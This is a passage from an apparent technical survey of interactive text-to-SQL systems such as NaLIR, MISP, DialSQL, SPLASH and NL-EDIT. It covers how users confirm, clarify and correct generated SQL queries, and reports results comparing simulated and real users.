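In a separate comparison with ten workers in each group, the highlights cut the average time for 20 questions from 24.7 to 16.2 minutes, with no change in correctness. They helped people dismiss bad candidates quickly, but they cannot replace the text, because different queries can mark the same cells. For example, "more than 4" games and "at least 5 and also less than 17" highlight the same cells in a table where nobody played more than 16.

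These results came from a weak parser, and some of its errors were easy to see. For a question about the difference between two players' awards, its top-ranked query subtracted one player's total from itself. Each query also covered only one table, so there were no joins that could lose rows. The workers' success at rejecting bad lists may therefore not extend to a modern parser that makes few errors, when those errors resemble the missing Archive row.

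### What a complete sentence costs

A complete description of the short department query might read: "For each department with at least one employee, show its name and number of employees. Departments without employees do not appear, and neither do employees without a department. Two departments with the same name appear separately." Only the part about departments without employees matters to the manager, but she cannot know that before reading the rest. A query for the largest department would need another sentence saying whether it returns one department or several in a tie.

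Long explanations are a problem when people must compare candidate queries. Without highlights, Berant's workers took about ten and a half seconds per description, even though each query covered only one table. Koutrika and colleagues found that ratings fell as queries grew, even for explanations written by people, and doubted that a full translation of a query with many joins and columns would be very useful. APEL's designers later went further and concluded that paraphrases cannot identify complex programs, so they showed users results instead.

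A system could also shorten the text by mentioning only what affects the current results. If every department has an employee, it could omit the sentence about empty departments. But the description would then be accurate only for the current data, and a manager who saved the query for next year would have no warning about empty departments.

### Explanations written by language models

Templates need a rule for every construction. According to the review *NLI4DB* (2025), Eleftherakis and colleagues had to extend Logos, a graph-based model for describing SQL, before it could handle features such as `LIMIT` and `LIKE`. Neural networks that learn to describe SQL from examples appeared in the 2010s, but *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2019) still used templates inspired by Koutrika's for its questions to users.

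Large language models don't have these gaps in coverage. Koutrika and colleagues needed special patterns to explain that a count of distinct years equal to 1 means "all in the same year", but a current model can usually work this out. *SQL-Factory* (2025) cites several studies in which models described SQL more reliably than they wrote it, though its own pipeline checks each description before keeping it.

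A model that has seen the user's question can repeat it instead of explaining the query. It might explain the inner-join query as "This counts how many employees each department has", which would fit the outer join equally well. McKeown's literal paraphrases had the same weakness, but a modern model can reword the question so well that the explanation looks independent of it. Some recommended designs encourage this repetition. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, suggests labelling each part of a query with the phrase it came from, so that `year = 2023` points to "in 2023". This helps a user trace the query, but if the column records when someone entered a sale rather than when it happened, the label makes a wrong condition look right.

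It is safer to draft the explanation without using the question. *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025) describes a tool that first explains a query with the rules of STEPS, a system for stepwise explanations, and then has a language model rephrase the result. The tool matches the steps with phrases in the question only after that. If the rules do not cover a query, the model writes the explanation itself. Xu and colleagues also use a model to shorten their exact descriptions into natural requests, and a second model to check whether any requirements were lost, changed or added. Both methods depend on the model not dropping a detail to make the text smoother, which is how the template for students and instructors went wrong.

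One can test a description by asking a model to rewrite the SQL from the text alone, much as Koutrika asked her experts to do. *BenchPress* (2025) used this test to compare descriptions written by people, by a language model, and by people with a model's help. Those written by people with a model's help most often received the top grade. A failed rebuild suggests that the description is missing something, but the test does not prove that a lay reader will understand it.

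The most detailed recent measurement is in *Value-grounded schema-graph reasoning for auditable Text-to-SQL in electronic medical records*, where Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to write a series of steps before the final query. Each step pairs an English sentence with a fragment of SQL. Every table, column, value, calculation and join in the final queries also occurred in the fragments, and between 99.6% and 100% of what the fragments contained reached the final query. These figures compare the fragments only with the final queries, so they don't measure whether each English sentence matches its fragment.

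The steps and the query can also agree and both be wrong. One question was how many patients had code 5771, which in the hospital's data stands for both a diagnosis, chronic pancreatitis, and an operation, radical cystectomy. The model counted patients with the diagnosis, while the reference query counts those who had the operation. The explanation mentioned diagnoses, so a doctor who meant the operation could object. In another case, a version of the model without access to the stored values looked for "bowel obstruction" in the column `SHORT_TITLE` instead of `DIAGNOSIS`. The explanation correctly named the column the query used, but a doctor who does not know how the hospital stores its records could hardly tell that it was the wrong one. Qiu and colleagues report no test with clinicians.

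Writing the steps also lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 90.7% to 87.0%. Accuracy rose to 94.3% only when the system supplied matching values and column names from the database.

Qiu and colleagues measured consistency, which they distinguish from faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Outside databases, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested the faithfulness of three language models' explanations by comparing the concepts in them with the concepts that most affected the models' answers. Some explanations were plausible but unfaithful, which can make users overconfident.

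For a person checking a query, it matters more whether the text describes the SQL on the screen or only the question. Nobody seems to have measured this directly. An experimenter could remove the word `LEFT` from a correct query, have a model explain the altered query once with the user's question in view and once without it, and count how often the explanation still includes the departments that the query now drops.

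## NaLIR, DialSQL and MISP: asking the user when the parser is unsure

A full explanation of a query covers every part of it, including the parts the parser got right. Other systems ask only about the doubtful parts. This saves the user a lot of reading, but the system has to find its own likely mistakes, and it won't ask about any mistake it misses.

### NaLIR's three rounds of choices

*Constructing an Interactive Natural Language Interface for Relational Databases* (Li and Jagadish, 2014) presented NaLIR, which interprets a question in three rounds. The paper's main example is a request to a database of academic papers: "Return authors who have more papers than Bob in VLDB after 2000."

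In the first round, NaLIR compares each word of the question with the names and values in the database, by spelling and by meaning, and keeps every match above a threshold. For example, "VLDB" matches both a conference and a journal, so NaLIR picks the conference by default and shows the journal as an alternative. The default also depends on neighbouring words. "Database" could be a keyword or a research area, but in the phrase "the database area" NaLIR chooses the research area.

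The second round concerns the structure of the sentence. The grammar program NaLIR relied on wrongly attached "VLDB" to "Bob". NaLIR rearranges the parts of the sentence until they fit the database, and offers the user up to five versions in English.

In the last round, NaLIR fills in what the sentence leaves out. The user might want to compare the author's papers with everything Bob has written, or only with what he published in VLDB after 2000. NaLIR adds the restriction to Bob's side, underlines it, and lets the user cancel it. Working in rounds keeps the lists short. Five structures with three optional additions each would make forty complete interpretations, but the user reviews only five structures and then three additions.

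Li and Jagadish tested NaLIR on fourteen people who knew little SQL but were fluent in Chinese and English. The participants read each task in Chinese and typed their question in English, so they could not copy the wording of the task. They had three minutes per task. For comparison, they also used the database's own website, which let them narrow down results by clicking on categories (faceted search).

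| Tasks completed | NaLIR with choices | NaLIR without choices | Faceted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34 of 34 | 26 of 32 | 20 of 33 |
| Medium | 34 of 34 | 23 of 34 | 18 of 32 |
| Hard | 20 of 30 | 15 of 32 | 18 of 33 |
| All | 88 of 98 | 64 of 98 | 56 of 98 |

The middle column is the better comparison for judging the choices because it differs from the first only in whether NaLIR offered them. But everyone first used NaLIR without the choices, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. Hard tasks also took longer with the choices, averaging 103 seconds instead of 51.

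Without the choices, more than thirty tasks failed, and the participants noticed only seven of these failures, five of them because the result was empty. Most of the wrong answers they accepted were totals and other aggregates, which nobody can check by looking at the number. With the choices, ten tasks failed, and the participants accepted a wrong answer in four of them because NaLIR's explanation was ambiguous. The share of failures they noticed therefore rose from about one in five to about six in ten, although ten failures are too few for a firm figure.

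### Multiple-choice questions after the parser has finished

NaLIR finds ambiguities with hand-written rules. *DialSQL* (Gur, Yavuz and colleagues, 2018) instead trains a neural network to find likely errors in a query that another parser wrote. The network predicts the kind of error, marks the piece of SQL that contains it, and proposes replacements.

One example in the DialSQL paper is the question "What are the countries that joined the NATO before 2004?" The parser's query counts the countries instead of listing them, and it looks for those that joined in 2004. DialSQL first asks whether the user wants the total number of results. The user says no, and DialSQL offers a choice between the average and all the results. It then asks whether the date of joining is 2004. The user says no again and chooses between countries that joined before 2004 and those that received an invitation before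 2004.

Nobody had recordings of such conversations to train on, so Gur and colleagues generated them. They introduced random errors into correct queries, and a simulated user, a program that answers from the reference query, helped to repair them. They then tested DialSQL on 100 questions, with three people answering for each. The parser alone produced 58 queries that matched the reference, compared with 75 when a simulated user helped and 65 when people did. The people still rated their exchanges 2.86 out of 3 on average, so they had little sense that anything was going wrong.

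PIIA, the method Li, Chen and colleagues present in *What Do You Mean by That?* (2020), doesn't need access to the parser's internals, since the parser may have been bought from another company. It uses templates to turn the parser's SQL back into English, then matches the result word by word with the user's question. A word without a good match probably points to something the parser missed. In a question about students' pets, the unmatched words were "cat" and "aged". For each such word, the user picks from three names or operations that might fit, or says that the word is a value in the data or that none of the options apply. PIIA then rewrites the question, for example replacing "aged" with "whose pet_age is", and the parser tries again.

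This catches parts of the question that are missing from the query. It would not catch the missing Archive department. The templates leave out joins and grouping, which people rarely mention in their questions, so the English version of the faulty query would match the manager's question well.

### How MISP decides to ask

MISP, a four-part system by Yao and colleagues, asks the user questions while the parser is still generating the query, whereas DialSQL and PIIA ask only after the query is finished.

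The state is the query so far, a list of components *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₜ. A component is a small decision, such as which column to return, whether to count or average it, or which value to filter by.

The error detector looks at the newest component and decides whether to ask about it. Yao and colleagues tried two triggers. The simpler one uses the probability that the parser gives to the component, and asks if it is below a threshold:

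*p*(*o*ₜ) < *p*\*

The other uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the neural network. MISP runs the parser ten times with different parts switched off, which gives ten slightly different sets of network settings *W*₁, …, *W*₁₀. If the probability of the component changes a lot from run to run, the parser's preference for it is fragile. MISP asks if the standard deviation is above a threshold:

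SD[*p*(*o*ₜ | *W*₁), …, *p*(*o*ₜ | *W*₁₀)] > *s*\*

The question generator puts the component into a yes-or-no question template, such as "Does the system need to return information about [column name]?"

After the user answers, the world model updates the state. It is mostly the parser with some options blocked. After a "yes", the parser keeps the component and moves on to the next. After a "no", it cannot use that component in the same place again, so it proposes its next-best candidate. MISP allows three alternatives, and if the user rejects those too, it restores the original component.

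### A dialogue with MISP

Suppose that MISP handles the NATO question with a threshold of 0.95, and that its parser starts out with the same two mistakes. (The probabilities here are invented.)

The parser chooses the column `country` with probability 0.99, so MISP asks nothing. The parser then chooses to count the countries with probability 0.60, so MISP asks whether the system needs to return the "number of" countries. The user says no, which rules out counting, and the parser's next candidate is to do no calculation. MISP's template for this case asks whether the system needs to return a value "after any mathematical calculations" on the column, and the user says no again. This second "no" confirms the parser's choice, whereas the first rejected it, so a hurried user could easily answer wrongly.

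For the condition, the parser picks the column `date of join` with probability 0.97, and MISP again doesn't ask the user about it. The parser gives "equals" a probability of only 0.55, so MISP asks whether the date of joining should equal some value. The user says no, then says yes to "is less than". The parser fills in 2004 with high probability, and the finished query lists the countries that joined before 2004.

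The user needs no SQL for any of this. But if the parser had picked `date of invitation` with probability 0.97, MISP would have shown no question and the query would have been wrong. Even a question might not have helped, because MISP presents one candidate at a time, whereas DialSQL shows the two dates side by side. A user who doesn't know that the table has a better column may say yes to the worse one.

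### Simulated users and real ones

In tests with simulated users, MISP raised the execution accuracy of SQLova, then the best openly available parser for WikiSQL, from 85.3% to 93.9% with 0.77 questions per query. Accuracy reached 99.1% when MISP asked about every component and allowed ten alternatives, but that took 6.6 questions per query. In simulations with the older parser SQLNet, MISP outperformed DialSQL while asking fewer than half as many questions.

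The probability trigger worked better than the dropout trigger on WikiSQL. At a similar number of questions, about half of the questions from SQLova's dropout trigger concerned components that were already right, compared with 29% of those from the probability trigger. On Spider, the parser was right only 19% of the time, and about 60% of the probability trigger's questions concerned mistakes that MISP could not repair, often because an earlier component was already wrong. For example, if the parser has chosen the wrong column for a condition, no value will make the condition right, and MISP does not go back to change the column.

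Yao and colleagues then replaced the simulated user with three graduate students who knew only the basics of SQL. For each parser, all three worked through the same 100 questions and could see the question and the column names. The table shows their results beside those for DialSQL and PIIA. PIIA's volunteers were thirty liberal-arts students who knew no SQL and worked on 300 Spider questions.

| System and parser | No questions | Simulated user | Real users |
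|---|---|---|---|
| DialSQL with SQLNet (query match) | 58% | 75% | 65% |
| MISP with SQLNet (execution) | 66% | 81% | 71.7% |
| MISP with SQLova (execution) | 89% | 95% | 88% |
| MISP with SyntaxSQLNet (query match) | 18% | 29% | 23% |
| PIIA with IRNet (query match) | 49% | 54.7% | 52.7% |
| PIIA with IRNet and BERT (query match) | 60.7% | 62.7% | 62.2% |

Real users gained less than simulated ones in every row. With SQLNet, the graduate students achieved a bit more than a third of the improvement seen in simulation. With SQLova, the answers did not improve, even though the students responded to about one question for every two queries. The drop from 89% to 88% is three answers out of 300, too few to show that the questions did harm, and the share of queries that matched the reference rose slightly, from 83% to 83.7%.

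PIIA lost the least, but its gain with a simulated user was also the smallest, at less than six points over IRNet. The option "None" may also have helped, since users could leave a word alone when no suggestion fitted.

### What borrowed questions explain

Yao and colleagues interviewed the students and concluded that they often had not understood the questions. Other people had written the questions for WikiSQL, and some were vague or contained unfamiliar names. One was "name the city for kanjiža". The table lists Kanjiža as an "Urban Settlement", which the students could hardly have known from the column names. Yao and colleagues found that the question was ambiguous or the reference query was wrong in 80% of the cases where a student's choice differed from the simulator's.

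To test this explanation, they repeated the SQLova experiment but let the students see the table's contents and the reference query before they started. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the simulated user's 95%.

This shows that the students could understand MISP's questions and answer them correctly when they knew what the query should contain, but not that they would have done so knowing only what they wanted to find out. The reference query names the right column and calculation, so a student with rudimentary SQL could compare those names with the ones in MISP's question. A real user doesn't have that query. Someone from Kanjiža may know exactly which place they mean but not that the table lists it under "Urban Settlement". Because the experiment removed three obstacles at once (unclear intent, unknown data, and the step from intent to columns), it doesn't show how much each one matters.

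The 80% figure also combines ambiguous questions with wrong reference queries. On an ambiguous question, the student may have guessed wrong. When the reference query was wrong, the student may have been right and still lost the point, while the simulated user, who answers from the reference, gained it. Yao and colleagues gave the students the extra information only for SQLova. They argue that the questions a strong parser gets wrong are mostly hard for people too. That argument applies less well to SQLNet, which made about three times as many errors on its sample, presumably including many on easy questions. With SQLNet, the students still fell more than nine points short of the simulation.

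Yao and colleagues proposed a better experiment, in which people see a few rows of a table and write their own questions about it. They would then know what they meant without having seen the answer.

*Did You Mean...?* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2023) tested confirmation on a task that did not require users to understand unfamiliar table contents. Its parser translated requests to a digital assistant into programs, and a second neural network translated each program back into an English request. Mechanical Turk workers compared the original request with the back-translated one and decided whether they had the same intent. The test used 100 programs in which the parser had little confidence, and 67 of them were wrong.

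Majority votes of three workers approved 37 of the 67 wrong programs and 31 of the 33 right ones. In the terms of the opening section, *c* was 45% and *a* was 94%, so confirmation multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.7. These results are close to those for the hypothetical user in that section, who caught half of the errors.

The workers were not necessarily careless, because the second network sometimes described two different programs with essentially the same English sentence, so workers could not tell them apart. This caused even more trouble when workers could choose from a list. Excluding seven requests that they rewrote themselves, their choices fixed 5 of 39 wrong programs and broke 4 of 54 right ones.

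### When a question is worth asking

MISP's threshold is easy to interpret only if the parser is calibrated, which means that its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the components that a calibrated parser gives a 90% probability are correct. Yao and colleagues left calibration to future work.

Even with a calibrated parser, the right threshold depends on the user. A component with a 94% chance of being right falls just below MISP's threshold of 0.95, so it triggers a question. A simulated user never makes a mistake, so asking can only help. But a person might wrongly reject 5% of right components and catch only half of the wrong ones. Among 100 components like this one, that person would reject 4.7 right ones and 3 wrong ones, which leaves the queries worse than before unless they also reject the wrong replacements. For this person, asking helps only when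 the component's probability of being right is below about 91%, even if every justified rejection leads to the right replacement. A threshold tuned on simulated users will therefore produce too many questions for real ones, which may partly explain what happened with SQLova.

Language models can be very badly calibrated when they state their confidence. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, review its own BIRD queries, revise them, and say how confident it was. Its average confidence was 97%, but only 47% of the revised queries were right. The expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 50 percentage points.

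A useful confidence score must also be higher for right queries than for wrong ones, which calibration alone does not guarantee. A parser that is right 85% of the time and reports 85% for every query is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the user choose which queries to check. Richardson measured how often the right query scored higher in a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong query, where guessing would achieve 50%. The model's own probability for its query achieved 67%, and checking whether the query ran and returned rows achieved only 50%. The best single signal, at 78%, was the verdict of another, larger model that read the question and the query. Combining verdicts from two companies' models raised this to 82%, and the combined score was also well calibrated.

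### Confidence in a token and confidence in a meaning

Parsers produce queries one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assign probabilities to tokens, but the user needs the whole query to be right. Suppose a query has ten components, and the parser gives each a well-calibrated 97% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. At a threshold of 0.95, MISP would ask no questions. The chance that all ten components are right is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so roughly one such query in four would be wrong.

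*Calibrated Interpretation* (2022) also argues that confidence in the whole program matters most for safety, because the system runs the program as a whole. The paper explains that researchers measure calibration for single tokens by giving the parser the correct beginning of a program and looking at its next prediction. In use, that beginning may be wrong. A parser that has wrongly settled on the date of invitation can still be very confident about "before" and "2004", and those high probabilities don't show that the column is wrong.

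A low probability can also arise because the parser has several ways to write the same thing. For a count of departments, it might split the probability between `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(id)`, which give the same number if every department has an id, or between two abbreviations for the same table. Asking the user to choose between such equivalents would waste their time. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* describes scores that correct for this by giving less weight to abbreviations and formatting, and by treating equivalent tokens as one.

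Another remedy is to sample several complete queries and see how far they agree. *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (2025) counts how often each clause recurs in the samples, which could show where the parser is unsure. One can also run the samples and compare their results, which ignores differences in how the queries are written. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025) found this the most reliable method that needs no access to the model's internal probabilities. But Richardson found that for GPT-4o-mini on BIRD, agreement in the exact text predicted correctness better than agreement in the results (68% against 61%). Different queries can also return the same results by accident, as the two department queries do when no department is empty.

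Probabilities, like agreement among samples, miss a misreading that the model always repeats. If nearly all the queries in a parser's training data use the inner join, the parser may give `JOIN` a probability of 99% for the manager's question. That number reflects how people usually write such queries, and says little about whether this manager wants to see Archive. Xu and colleagues found the same uniformity across models. When they asked for "the average rental price per day" of films, which one can calculate in two ways, all four of the models they tested chose the same one. A better trigger would look for two interpretations that the question allows, however improbable the parser considers one of them. (APEL, a later system, also chose its questions differently, by how much the answer would narrow down the candidates.)

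Newer language models can write their own clarification questions, so they don't need MISP's templates, but they still have to recognise when to ask. In *ABISS*, Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, nine of them open-source, and found that the models treated about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable. Most of the accuracy the models lost on ambiguous questions came from answering without asking. When they asked and got a relevant reply, their SQL accuracy was on average within three points of what it was when they knew the intended meaning from the start. The replies came from simulated users who had been given that meaning, and MISP also did best with users of this kind.

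## SPLASH and NL-EDIT: correcting a query in one's own words

MISP and DialSQL let users correct only the parts of a query that the system asks about. Users who see the whole interpretation and can reply in their own words can also point out errors the parser made with high confidence. *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision* (2019) describes an early system of this kind, which learned two parsers together, one for questions and one for users' comments on the first parser's errors.

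*Speak to your Parser* (Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah, 2020) applied the idea to SQL. The user asks a question and gets an answer and an explanation of the query in numbered steps. If a step is wrong, the user types a correction, such as "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations". A correction model must then produce the right query from the question, the table and column names, the wrong query and the user's correction.

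### Collecting the corrections

Elgohary and colleagues built a dataset called SPLASH to train and test such models. They ran the Seq2Struct parser, which was right on about 41% of Spider's development questions, and kept the queries that did not match the reference. They also kept some second-ranked queries that scored almost as high as the parser's first. They then used templates to turn the queries into steps.

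Ten annotators who knew no SQL then wrote the corrections. For each question, they saw the steps, the names of the tables and columns, and two sample rows from each table. They did not see the query's result, so they could not spot a mistake from an implausible number. One question asked for the name and salary of instructors who advise students from the Math department, but the only step was to find instructors whose own department is Math. The annotators had to describe the mistake in at most fifteen words, without rewriting the steps, and took six minutes on average. A second group paraphrased the corrections, which brought SPLASH to 9,314 pairs of questions and corrections.

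Three or fewer changes would have repaired the query in 78% of cases, and the typical change was to swap one table or column name for another. The error that dropped the Archive department could not have occurred in SPLASH, because Spider's reference queries use only inner joins and none would have restored the department. The templates also describe every join as finding the "corresponding rows" in another table, so an annotator would have had no hint that a department was missing.

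The best correction model in 2020, adapted from the conversational parser EditSQL, fixed 25.2% of the test queries. When Elgohary and colleagues shuffled the corrections so that each query came with a sentence about a different query, the model fixed only 5.6%, so it had been using what people wrote.

The reported human accuracy of 81.5% is the share of 200 sampled natural-language corrections that fully described the necessary change. Nobody fixed any queries to produce this number. Another 13.5% of the corrections covered only some of the mistakes, and 5% just rephrased the question. A person who knew SQL could have filled some of these gaps by rereading the question, so 81.5% is not a strict upper limit.

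### From a sentence to a list of edits

A correction usually concerns a small part of the query, so a model that rewrites the whole query can spoil parts that were right. Elgohary, Meek and colleagues (2021), in *NL-EDIT*, therefore trained a model to predict only the changes. Their main example uses a table that records, among other things, which candidate each vote went to:

| vote_id | candidate_id |
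|---|---|
| 4235 | 1 |
| 2355 | 2 |
| 1894 | 2 |

A second table gives candidate 1 as Donald Trump and candidate 2 as Joe Biden. The user asks for the full name of the candidate with the most votes, and the parser writes a query equivalent to this one:

```sql
SELECT first_name
FROM votes
JOIN candidates ON votes.candidate_id = candidates.candidate_id
GROUP BY vote_id
ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC
LIMIT 1
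```

Grouping by `vote_id` puts each vote in its own group. All three groups have one row, so they tie, and the database returns whichever comes up first, in this case "Donald". In the two-step explanation, step 1 counts the rows in Votes for each `vote_id`, and step 2 finds the first name with the largest count.

The user replies, "It should be candidate id in step 1", and adds that step 2 should find the last name too. NL-EDIT translates this into three edits:

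- `GROUP BY`: remove `vote_id`
- `GROUP BY`: add `candidate_id`
- `SELECT`: add `last_name`

An ordinary program then applies the edits, with no further guessing:

```sql
SELECT first_name, last_name
FROM votes
JOIN candidates ON votes.candidate_id = candidates.candidate_id
GROUP BY candidate_id
ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC
LIMIT 1
```

(In a real database, the query would have to specify which table's `candidate_id` to group by.) Biden's two votes are now in one group and Trump's single vote is in another, so the answer is Joe Biden.

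The model has to interpret the user's correction in context. "Find last name" could mean "as well as the first name" or "instead of it", and only the words "full name" in the question show which is meant. NL-EDIT also uses the explanation instead of the SQL as input, because users respond to the explanation and write phrases like "for each candidate", never "group by".

Edits also make it easy to generate training data. Elgohary and colleagues started from correct queries, introduced up to four random errors into each, and used templates to write a sentence describing how to undo them. Training NL-EDIT on 50,000 such examples before training it on SPLASH raised the share of queries it corrected from 35.0% to 41.2%. This score ignores the values in conditions, so a query that filters on the wrong year can still count as corrected.

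NL-EDIT reduced the number of errors in 72% of the queries and increased it in 17%. In one failure, the user asked it to remove the condition that the country equals USA from a query about Alton airport, and it also removed the condition that named the airport. A user who trusted the system to follow the instruction would probably not reread all the steps. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) argues that free-form feedback can be as hard to interpret as the original question, and proposes that users edit the explanation directly.

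### Stronger parsers, smaller gains

NL-EDIT was trained on Seq2Struct's mistakes. To see whether it could correct other parsers, Elgohary and colleagues collected new corrections for three of them. *Correcting Semantic Parses with Natural Language through Dynamic Schema Encoding* (Glenn, Dakle and Raghavan, 2023) later tested its own model, DestT5, on the same parsers and on a newer one, T5-large. DestT5 first predicts which tables and columns the correct query needs, then writes the query.

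| Parser | Right without help | Errors fixed by NL-EDIT | Gain in points | Errors fixed by DestT5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Struct | 41.3% | 41.1% | 20.3 | 53.4% | 26.2 |
| EditSQL | 57.6% | 28.0% | 8.9 | 31.8% | 10.2 |
| TaBERT | 65.2% | 22.7% | 5.9 | 31.5% | 8.1 |
| RAT-SQL | 69.7% | 21.3% | 4.3 | 28.4% | 5.7 |
| T5-large | 71.2% | – | – | 26.1% | 2.8 |

The gains shrink partly because a better parser leaves fewer errors to fix, but the models also fix a smaller share of those errors. Elgohary and colleagues found about as many mistakes per query as before, but the queries were more complex and had longer explanations, and they suspect the model had trouble finding the mistakes. The last figure in the table is too low because Glenn and colleagues had corrections for only 112 of T5-large's roughly 300 errors and counted the rest as unfixed.

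DestT5's high score on Seq2Struct's errors owes little to the users' corrections. Shuffling the corrections lowered it by only 1.8 points. An ordinary T5 parser, newer than Seq2Struct and trained on Spider without any corrections, got 50.0% of the same questions right, almost as many as DestT5. Some of NL-EDIT's success did not depend on the corrections either, since a version that was not given the users' sentences still fixed 19.8% of the queries. Seq2Struct made certain mistakes so regularly that a model could learn to fix them without being told what was wrong.

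### Users who already know that something is wrong

All these gains assume that users object to every wrong query and to no right ones. The test sets contain only queries that an annotator had already rejected, so they measure how well a model applies a correction, not whether a user would think to make one.

The annotation of SPLASH provides some evidence of how well people detect wrong queries. Elgohary and colleagues included 427 correct queries among the 5,409 they showed to annotators, who could tick a box to say that all the steps were correct. The annotators ticked it for 96.4% of the correct queries. They also ticked it for 279 queries that did not match the reference, but on inspection about 95% of these were correct and just written differently. The annotators therefore accepted about 13 of some 4,700 wrong queries and caught more than 99%.

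No other group of users in this research comes close to that figure, and the conditions explain much of the difference. The annotators were told to look for mistakes and that "something is wrong with the steps", which was true for about nine queries in ten. Elgohary and colleagues also reviewed samples of their work and replaced anyone who was careless. The parser was weak enough to confuse an adviser's department with a student's. Still, the annotators did not reject everything, so people without SQL can evidently compare a question with a list of steps when they have a reason to do it carefully, though a user whose last twenty answers were right has much less reason to.

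How much NL-EDIT helps depends on how well users can tell wrong queries from correct ones, as a rough calculation for RAT-SQL shows. RAT-SQL answered about 721 of Spider's 1,034 development questions correctly, and NL-EDIT fixed about 44 of the rest. If users noticed only half of the errors, NL-EDIT would fix about 22. If they also objected to 3.6% of the correct queries, as the SPLASH annotators did, and every needless correction spoiled the query, they would lose about 26 correct answers, and the system would do slightly worse than RAT-SQL alone.

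### Correcting one step at a time

A long explanation makes it hard for the user to say where the mistake is. In *Towards Transparent Interactive Semantic Parsing via Step-by-Step Correction*, Mo, Lewis and colleagues (2021) split the query into smaller questions and let the user correct each one. Their system queried Freebase, a large collection of facts similar to DBpedia, which has thousands of properties that could be confused with one another.

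Suppose a user asks for the official language of the country that contains the Al Sharqia Governorate. The system shows its interpretation as two questions, the first about which country contains the governorate and the second about that country's capital. The user corrects the second question by replacing "capital" with "official language". Users can also insert or delete questions, and the system shows the answer to each one so they can see where the error occurs.

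Mo and colleagues collected 10,374 dialogues of this kind in a dataset called INSPIRED. The corrections raised the share of queries that matched the reference from 52.3% to 73.5%. Using the parser's second choice, without help from users, would have raised it only to 55.8%.

In these dialogues, however, a program rather than a person found the mistakes and decided how to fix them. It compared the parser's query with the reference and worked out which steps to replace, insert or delete. Fourteen crowdworkers then rephrased the program's stilted questions in natural English. To try the method on other parsers, Mo and colleagues used a simulated user designed to detect errors perfectly. With this simulated user, a stronger parser improved from 60.9% to 75.1%, and to 79.0% when the user was allowed three attempts.

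The researchers planned a study in which people would find and correct the errors themselves, and crowdworkers later tested several versions of the system. In a talk notice from Ohio State University, one of the researchers calls the technical side "a bit outdated" work from the "pre-LLM era" and presents the study mainly as a source of lessons about evaluating dialogue systems.

### Simulated corrections and language models

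At six minutes per correction, people would need a long time to write a new dataset for every new parser. In *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing*, Yan, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to write the corrections instead. A program compares the wrong query with the right one and fills in a template such as "find [right column] in place of [wrong column]". The model then rewrites this as a person might phrase it.

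A correction model trained on SPLASH fixed 25.7% of EditSQL's errors, and adding about 2,400 simulated corrections of EditSQL's mistakes to the training data raised this to 29.2%. Simulated corrections left in raw template form produced no improvement, so the natural wording mattered. Yan and colleagues also replaced most of SPLASH's human-written training corrections with simulated ones, and keeping as little as 5% of the human corrections gave results comparable to the full set.

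Both tests used corrections written by people, which makes them more convincing than tests with a simulated user. The simulator always knows the right query, so its corrections are meant to be accurate and complete. But people sometimes blame the wrong step or mention only one of three mistakes, and a model trained mostly on ideal corrections has few examples of such corrections to learn from.

Current language models can usually revise a query from a plain sentence without learning a special notation for edits, so researchers have turned to longer exchanges and to remembering what users said. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) observes that language models do very well on single questions, but that most real work with databases takes several turns because requests are ambiguous, queries fail and users change their minds. *Utilizing Past User Feedback for More Accurate Text-to-SQL*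 (Urban, Ding and colleagues) uses earlier questions and their translations to improve later translations. *FD-NL2SQL* (Chowdhury, Anvekar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for clinical data that adds accepted queries to its stock of examples.

Detecting errors matters more when corrections are saved, because a mistaken approval can also affect later answers. The agent in *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL* (2025) has instructions never to return an unconfirmed query. It must get feedback from an "Expert agent" at least once before answering, and it may not ask that agent for the correct SQL. This moves the job of noticing errors from the person who asked the question to a person or program that is supposed to know the database better.

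## DIY, STEPS and SQLucid: showing a query step by step

The annotators who wrote SPLASH's corrections saw each query as numbered steps, which they could only read. Later tools let users run a query up to a certain step and look at the table it has produced so far. Some also let users rewrite the step that went wrong.

A SQL query begins with `SELECT`, but the database starts with `FROM` and `JOIN`, applies the filters in `WHERE`, forms the groups, and only then selects what to return. Stepwise tools split the query into these clauses, put them in roughly that order and describe each one in a sentence. If a query contains another query, the tool explains the inner one first, then refers to its result when explaining the outer one.

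### Where Archive disappears

The department query has no filter, so three steps are enough. The wording below roughly follows the rules of STEPS, one of these tools.

| Step | Explanation | Table so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In table departments and table employees | Sales–Ana, Sales–Ben, Legal–Chloe |
| 2 | Group the records based on the department's id and name | Sales (Ana, Ben), Legal (Chloe) |
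| 3 | Return the department's name and the number of employees | Sales 2, Legal 1 |

Archive disappears in step 1, but the sentence for that step doesn't show this. STEPS translates `JOIN` as "and table", which most readers would take to mean that everything in both tables is still there. Only the last column shows the loss, and only to someone who remembers Archive or compares the rows with the list of departments. Counting rows doesn't help, because there are three departments and the joined table also has three rows. In a firm with four hundred departments and five thousand employees, the table after step 1 would have about five thousand rows, so a missing department would be harder to notice there than in the final result.

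A tool could make the loss easier to see by showing the departments alone first, so that Archive appears in the first table but not the second. STEPS combines `FROM` and `JOIN` into one step because they are easier to translate together, so none of its steps shows a table containing Archive.

### DIY: a sample small enough to check by hand

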